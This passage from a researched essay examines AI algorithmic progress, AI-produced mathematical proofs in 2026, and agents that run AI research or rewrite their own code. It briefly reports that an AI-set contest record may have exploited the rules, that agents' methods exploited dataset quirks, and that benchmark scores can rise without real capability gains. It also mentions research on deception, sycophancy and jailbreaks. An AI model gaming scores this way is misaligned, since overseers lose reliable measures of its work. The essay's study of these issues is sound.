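These numbers are rough. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their curves across about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023. Raising or lowering the gap between the two values of α by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000, although the two largest changes still account for most of it. Mixture-of-experts may also contribute more than the breakdown shows. The breakdown uses a gain of 2 times at every scale, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites studies that estimate the gain at 7 or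 20 times and found that it grows with the amount of computing.

### What follows if rare ideas did most of the work

This seems to weaken the argument from perspiration. If one architecture supplied nearly three-quarters of the progress, an AI that can do everything except invent architectures would speed up only the remaining quarter.

But the transformer's gain had not reached 352 times in 2017. Most of the increase from 77 came later, as companies trained larger models, and it required no further idea as big as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against dense transformers. A rare idea can keep producing gains for years, and the people who obtain those gains are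 the ones who get the larger training runs to work.

They also need more computing power every year, which better research does not automatically provide. Forethought, working from an earlier version of the breakdown, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. Had runs stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the transformer.

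Small steps could also contribute a larger share if AI made them faster than people have. If the 2.6 times in the last row of the table came from a steady supply of small improvements over 11 years, twice as many in the same period would have given 2.6² = 6.8 times, and ten times as many would have given 2.6^10, or about 14,000 times. The supply would probably run short long before then, because improvements overlap, as they did in the experiments where 21.7 shrank to 7.9.

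Rare ideas may become easier to find as computing power grows. Forethought observes that if the transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built version would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. Large experiments can therefore partly make up for a lack of research taste. But an idea that helps only at scale looks unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments. An automated researcher that ran thousands of them and no large ones could easily discard an idea as important as the transformer.

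### What follows if small steps did most of the work

A different experiment makes small steps look more important. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) took one published method for building and training a model, and one public collection of training text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations of method and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

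The data improved through a lot of ordinary work. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that had learned to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented that automated researchers could simply test improvements like these by training models on different data and comparing the results. If most progress is of this kind, AI could speed it up with little more than its present skills and enough computing power.

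Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As runs grow, memory runs out, training becomes unstable and communication between chips slows everything down. Much of model research has consisted of removing these obstacles one after another, which is the loop that Clark describes. Measurements of efficiency at a fixed small scale mostly don't capture this work. The gains from better data may be smaller in large models, which can learn from messy text that would overwhelm a small one.

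Patel and Han's result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown because the two cover different periods. The breakdown starts in 2012 and includes the invention of the transformer, while Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Most of the gain over a period that includes a change of architecture traces back to the new architecture, and most of the gain in the years afterwards comes from small steps. Claim B therefore depends heavily on how soon the next change of architecture is needed, and one such change in a decade is not enough to estimate a rate.

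Neither study includes the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning models of the past two years. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that, when it was introduced, it improved models about as much as using 10 times as much computing would have. Reinforcement learning is decades old. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it began to work for language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves. People still had to work out how to use it, but here too, earlier scaling helped make an old idea valuable.

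### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether the next steps need a breakthrough. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking with each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

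Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. The academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Exceptions included a professor who expected AI to search through the enormous number of choices that go into a model and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

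Fifteen of the 25, optimists and sceptics alike, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce any number of ideas. One PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine-learning models tend to pick up what is typical in their data. The same student expected that within one or two years AI would find ways to make training significantly more efficient, which fits the view that such improvements do not need a new paradigm.

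The split is better evidence about the two groups than about which of them is right. Field and colleagues chose 182 people to invite, partly through personal contacts, and about one in seven took part. One author alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail, but their employers depend on investors who want to hear about rapid progress. Several academics described a culture that rewards scepticism and treats talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly disreputable. All the interviews took place before the results of 2026.

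### How fast, and for how long

Every leading model still used the transformer in mid-2026, nine years after its invention, so estimates of progress since GPT-2 give some idea of how fast AI can improve without a new architecture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Training time includes gains from keeping the chips busier, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

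Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at cost instead. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests now costs $73, a drop by a factor of roughly 600. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimization for particular hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. The last three factors multiply to 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han's small models improved by 1.57 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a gain of about 10 times a year when it includes newer training methods, with a range of 2 to 50.

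Even the lowest of these rates adds up to a large change over a decade, so Clark is right that AI can advance a long way between paradigms. It is more doubtful that small steps could sustain a much faster pace. Byrnes points out that optimization for a given set of chips has a limit, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. He also thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correct settings for it, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

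The supply of computing will probably set the first limit. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* forecast that growth in computing would slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits, and that AI progress might slow two or three years later. Data could also run short, because most of the collections Patel and Han tested were better selections from the same scrape of the web. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it. If computing keeps growing until about 2029, the transformer and the small steps around it could plausibly sustain roughly the recent pace of AI research into the early 2030s. That pace would be much harder to sustain with a fixed supply of computing, and a new architecture would matter most then.

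## The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026

AI research has changed architecture only once in a decade, which is too little evidence to show whether models can find large ideas of their own. Mathematics offers more chances to test this because it has thousands of open problems, including famous ones that no known method had solved. In 2026, AI solved several of the most famous.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

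The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. In January, Feng et al. (2026) reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* on a trial of 700 problems that the list marked as open. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts judged the ones that passed an automatic screening. The trial produced 13 solutions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), solutions to eight of these problems had already been published. The other five seemed new, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four. The team singled out problem 1051, which they call, in a passage that Clark quotes, a "slightly non-trivial open Erdős problem of somewhat broader (mild) mathematical interest".

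*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a result from the same month as the first time AI solved an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution in print. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant.

So it was reasonable to be unimpressed. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy said in January that models "mainly combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly". Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said "I don't think models are there yet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) made this sound like a remark about all new results, but a commenter pointed out that Weil meant game-changing ones.

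In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements that exceed his limit. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, all with certificates in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 6 October it released 377, most of them from a single prompt.

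The largest results came in October and November. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026). The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

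In December, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in larger number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

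| Result | Who posed the problem | Who or what did the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1051 (January) | Erdős | Aletheia | Human experts |
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Erdős, 1946 | An OpenAI model | Human experts |
| Yang–Mills existence (October) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | An OpenAI model | A computer, then five outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Riemann, 1859 | Claude, with Alpöge guiding | Lean and independent checkers |
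| Minimum spanning trees (November) | Computer scientists, decades ago | GPT-6.2 Astra | The paper's three authors |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra (December) | Cohen and Lenstra, 1980s | Gemini 4 agents, with Pagano guiding | A computer, for the main theorems |
| Smooth 4D Poincaré (December) | Topologists, after Poincaré | An OpenAI model | Lean, for the main result |

People posed every one of these problems, so the results are evidence about AI's ability to solve problems but not its ability to pose them. Riemann posed a new problem in his 1859 paper. He connected the prime numbers to the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis came out of that connection.

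### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1. If no real part exceeds θ, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most roughly x^θ. Riemann conjectured that every real part is exactly ½, which would make the error about as small as it can be. The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", one of OpenAI's 377 October results, puts θ somewhere below 1, which no one had proved before.

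Anthropic's first attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed. In the summer Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, using 60 subordinate agents to vet them. It instead produced a theorem that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that, even on a very optimistic view, none of Claude's approaches could lead to a proof of the hypothesis. He may well have been right about those approaches, but the proof came about three months later by another route.

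Alpöge traces that route back to one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and dates the finished proof to 16 November. Its ancestor is an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, then

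N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

and a larger m gives a tighter limit. The obstacle to copying this for ordinary primes is that checking for repeated zeros means differentiating, and nobody can differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he chose the full-scale setting that resembled it. There he and Claude considered using theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, in place of repeated zeros. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should contain √X lifts, each replacing one repeat. Alpöge says there were tens of such steps, and that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

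His employer sells Claude, so he is not a neutral source, but the way he divides the credit is plausible. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Of the three layers of research, Alpöge supplied much of the taste, and Claude did the execution and a good part of the invention.

Alpöge released the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. Rubinstein also ran his own checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in 1,484,729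 declarations.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Rubinstein's readable guide is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. One expert wrote to Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's summary "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

### A faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees

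AI research also involves finding better algorithms, so a result in theoretical computer science is a closer comparison. Suppose a company wants to connect n towns by cable and knows the cost of each of m possible links. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. With four towns and link costs AB = 1, BC = 2, AC = 3, CD = 4 and BD = 5, it consists of AB, BC and CD, and costs 7.

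The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka gave a method in 1926. Each town picks its cheapest link, which joins the towns into clusters. Each cluster then picks its cheapest link to another cluster, and so on until only one is left. Every round at least halves the number of clusters and looks at each link about once, so the total work is roughly

m × log₂ n

For a million towns, that means looking at each link about 20 times. The ideal is linear time, where the number of times per link stays below a fixed limit however large the network grows.

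Computer scientists had come very close to an algorithm that takes linear time without making random choices. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) lists earlier methods, including a randomized algorithm that takes linear time on average and Bernard Chazelle's algorithm of 2000, which makes no random choices and takes about m × α steps on a network with m edges. Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows forever but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that anyone could build. The open question was whether an algorithm without random choices could eliminate α.

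On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a result on a question that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account of the work in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument. Because the question had been open for so long, the model could not have simply recalled a known trick. But any specialist could have given it the question in a sentence.

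The new result will hardly speed up any real program, because α was already so small. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running time. The new result implies that their algorithm also takes linear time, so a linear-time algorithm had already been in print since 2002. An AI can therefore settle a famous question about efficiency without making anything noticeably more efficient, which matters when people count such results as steps towards recursive self-improvement.

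Other researchers cited the result within the same month in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on the related problem of finding the shortest routes from one point. They also used two Astra models on some of their proofs.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

The distinct-capacity view predicts that models will combine known ideas but not form new frameworks. Mathematicians' judgments mostly fit this prediction, although several think highly of the combinations.

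The unit distance proof applied tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points on a plane. The Decoder quotes the combinatorialist Noga Alon, who wrote that it used them "in an elegant and clever way", and the number theorist Arul Shankar, who thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was more reserved about how much new geometry it contained. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, but also noted that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Terence Tao described a similar use of existing mathematics in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Everyone who had worked on that problem began with the same standard moves, but the model used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas and that nobody had thought to apply.

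The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the most informative case because experts have worked through it. The proof needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Number theorists had long expected that a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

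This doesn't support the claim that models can form new frameworks, but it shows that experts can be badly wrong about which problems require one. When specialists say that a problem needs a new concept, they mean that every combination of known concepts people have tried has failed, and people can try only a small fraction of the combinations. Some problems that seem to need a new concept therefore only need more search. This supports claim B, since AI research could get further by recombining known ideas than its practitioners expect.

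The Yang–Mills proof also drew heavily on earlier human work. The committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited that work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). September's advances on the equations of fluid flow also built on earlier human work. According to Tao (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial AI input, completed an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

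Nobody can say how many of the ideas in the Riemann proof are new until someone extracts them from the code. Alpöge describes one of the ideas he started from as "new and shocking", but also calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. The Cohen–Lenstra and Poincaré results are only days old.

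In Zhivotovskiy's description from early in the year, the word "combine" has held up better than "incorrectly". Weil's doubts about game-changing discoveries held up for less than a year, at least in mathematics. In May Clark found it mildly discouraging that AI had produced nothing to match Move 37, the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised Go experts in 2016. By late November the mathematician Yates (2026) was suggesting in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematics had had its own Move 37.

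Mathematicians also value a proof for the ideas it gives others to build on. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. An unreadable proof may be less of a loss if models do the later work. Alpöge and Claude needed only six weeks to get from OpenAI's October result to the Riemann hypothesis. One AI result contributed to another in this case, but a human expert made the connection, and neither result improved the models.

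### METR's search for an acceleration

Famous results can mislead, because nobody announces the failures. In August 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, looked for a more general effect. *How much has discovery accelerated?* plots as many public series of discoveries as METR could find and looks for a change of slope around January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. It counts every discovery, whoever made it, so it does not depend on anyone's account of what AI contributed.

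| Field | Some of the series | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL: 6 in 2025, 39 by 5 August 2026. Firefox: 210 in 2025, 342 by 4 August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers: 377 in January, 743 in July. Solutions to problems on well-known lists | Probable acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimization | Seven long-running records, including training speed, chess and text compression | No clear acceleration |

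The first two findings should be discounted somewhat. Reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but those that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Many of the extra finds may therefore matter less, although exploitation can lag by months or years. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of discovery. A better one is progress on the list of 100 open problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green. People had solved just under two of these a year since 2019, and in the first eight months of 2026 people and AI together solved two more and half of another. METR calls this kind of evidence weak, and it stopped collecting it before the autumn.

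The third finding bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, because one of the seven records, the nanoGPT speedrun, is a small-scale form of AI research. It is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on fixed hardware. By August it had five entries credited to AI, and together they made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. In another contest, which times the training of an image classifier, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a respectable gain but not unusually large by past standards. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its old rate of about 50 rating points a year, with one small change credited to a language model.

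METR suggests several explanations. Companies have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities than on breaking these records, and models may simply be worse at optimization. The data may be poor. Laboratories may also be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret, and some restrict what the public can do with their models. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude Fable 5 less helpful with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The public record is therefore a weak guide to what happens inside the companies. METR still found the result puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap method beat the state of the art on all five optimization problems they tried.

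### What a proof checker makes possible

A verifier checks reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right, and Lean is about as good a verifier as exists in any science. Besides providing a reward for training, it helps AI in two other ways.

It lets a system make a great many attempts. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each try. After 1,000 independent tries its chance of at least one success is

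1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

But someone has to find the good proof among the bad ones. If a human referee wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, the 1,000 tries will yield about ten accepted proofs that are wrong and, on average, one that is right. With a perfect checker, every accepted proof is right, and a low success rate only means that the model needs more tries. In the Aletheia trial in January, by contrast, experts had to sort through the model's prose proofs by hand.

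A checker also stops errors from accumulating. If each of the 1,484,729 declarations behind the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole proof would have only about a 23% chance of being free of errors. Few people would believe an unreadable proof with those odds. Checked results are safe to build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that every lemma added to Lean's library makes later proofs easier.

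Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted it, says people should ask of any AI-generated proof whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Computers can largely settle the last three questions, but the first needs a person who understands the mathematical question. Even checking a Lean proof successfully may not verify the written proof in the accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's September result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written one.

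An ordinary program can serve as a verifier without a formal proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but can be checked this way. Much of AI research has the same form, since people can test whether a program runs faster or whether a model trained on new data makes fewer errors. This is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI".

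The argument is sound for the parts of AI research that resemble the nanoGPT contest, but records there have been flat, which suggests that a good test is not enough. Other parts have worse tests: benchmark scores are noisy, and systems can raise them without becoming more capable. One claimed record on the image-classifier contest, set with Claude Fable, carries warnings that the entry may have exploited the rules.

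The proof checker Lean can conclusively check a proof, but small experiments can mislead researchers about a training method, and a full-scale test takes a large share of a company's computers. An automated researcher could attempt a theorem a thousand times in an afternoon, but it could run only a few full-scale tests of frontier models, so it would have to choose which ideas to test. Working with a proof checker would not give it practice at making that choice.

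## AI agents that run AI research experiments

Most AI research is tested by experiments with noisy scores rather than by a proof checker, and every attempt requires training or running a model. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents research problems of this kind and left them to experiment for days, though people chose the goal and how to score the results.

### What agents achieve when people set the goal

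*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April experiment by Anthropic. The aim was to find a training method that would make a strong model much better than the weak model that taught it. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels.

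Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% of it within five days, at a cost of about $22 per hour of agent time.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, adapted a known statistical technique to a new problem. The method prompted the strong model to judge each pair of answers, with the question phrased in several ways, and used the results to estimate where the weak supervisor tended to go wrong. It then calculated the probability that each label was correct, trained the strong model on those probabilities, and repeated the estimate with the improved model. Statisticians have used this kind of alternating estimate since the 1970s.

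People also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. A fixed workflow made the agents worse, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here, where each training run took less than two hours, but less plausible for frontier models, where a company can afford few full-scale tests.

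The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that recovered 78%. The production test therefore shows little about the 97% method. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured Sonnet's opinions too crudely, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

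Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems instead of one. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each problem the agents had three to five benchmarks. If c is the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closes on one benchmark, its overall score on n benchmarks is

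score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 64% of the distance on one benchmark and 4% on another scores 16%, not the ordinary average of 34%. A method therefore has to work on every benchmark to score well.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one graphics chip. The agents reduced all ten failures in small open models. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

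For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150 scored attempts, so part of its lead may be luck. If repeated scores of one method have a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods will score about 2.6 points too high.

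A second comparison avoids most of this problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents did not need an experienced researcher to suggest a method, at least once someone had defined the problem and its score. They did rely on earlier human work. Every run began with a literature review, and on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an approach published in 2023.

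One of their trials came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a model can do a useful part of training a stronger one. But Sonnet's data improved Opus's behaviour, and nobody tested whether it also made Opus a better researcher.

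All these agents were trying to raise a score. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead comes up with an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper on the results and reviews it. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' permission. One of them, which reported a negative result, scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication as agreed. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana itself judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

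Passing peer review shows that a paper looks like competent research, which is a weaker test than showing that a method works on hidden data. As evidence of this difference, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which judges rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage shrank once researchers had carried out the experiments.

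### Scores on AI research benchmarks

Benchmarks test parts of this work separately. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In December 2025, one of its creators declared the benchmark solved after an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. An Anthropic task measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small language model. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had made the program more than ten times faster.

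MLE-Bench consists of contests from the website Kaggle, in which competitors train models to make predictions from data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has replaced tasks that had become too easy, and even its revised set of 72 is closer to saturation than the original. PostTrainBench covers a later stage of development, in which agents have ten hours on one graphics chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. When Rank and colleagues introduced it in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers had trained.

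OpenAI combines several such tests into a self-improvement index. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, and that Sol trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 78% (32 of 41) on a test of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI considered this score too low to indicate a "High" capability for self-improvement, which it describes as similar to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. By November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

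Another of OpenAI's tests uses the nanoGPT task, training a small language model as fast as possible. Its score is the share of the original training time that an agent saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72%, which means training runs about 3.6 times faster. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the task does not show that a model can design and run frontier-scale training.

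Agents have not mastered even some routine work. In the 30 tasks of *AgentHPOBench* (2026), agents tuned the settings of a machine-learning experiment over several rounds. They usually improved on the starting point but often fell short of the published results. Still, models are getting steadily better at well-specified research tasks, and several of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

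### How agents rewrite their own code

An agent that can improve a training program can also work on the program that runs the agent. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely practical, so recent systems test changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works like this:

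1. It starts an archive with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and its harness.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent reads the record of its own failures on programming tasks and rewrites its harness to fix one of them.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that looks bad at first may lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model stayed the same. Many of the gains came from practical changes, such as better tools for editing files.

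AIDE², the system that Srikanth and colleagues built at the start-up Weco AI, applies a similar method to an agent that does AI research. It has two loops, one inside the other:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of a research agent with their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of AI research tasks, with the same fixed budget in dollars as every other version. It sees a public score for each solution that it tries.
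3. For each task it submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The average of these hidden scores is the new version's grade.
4. If the grade beats the previous best, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

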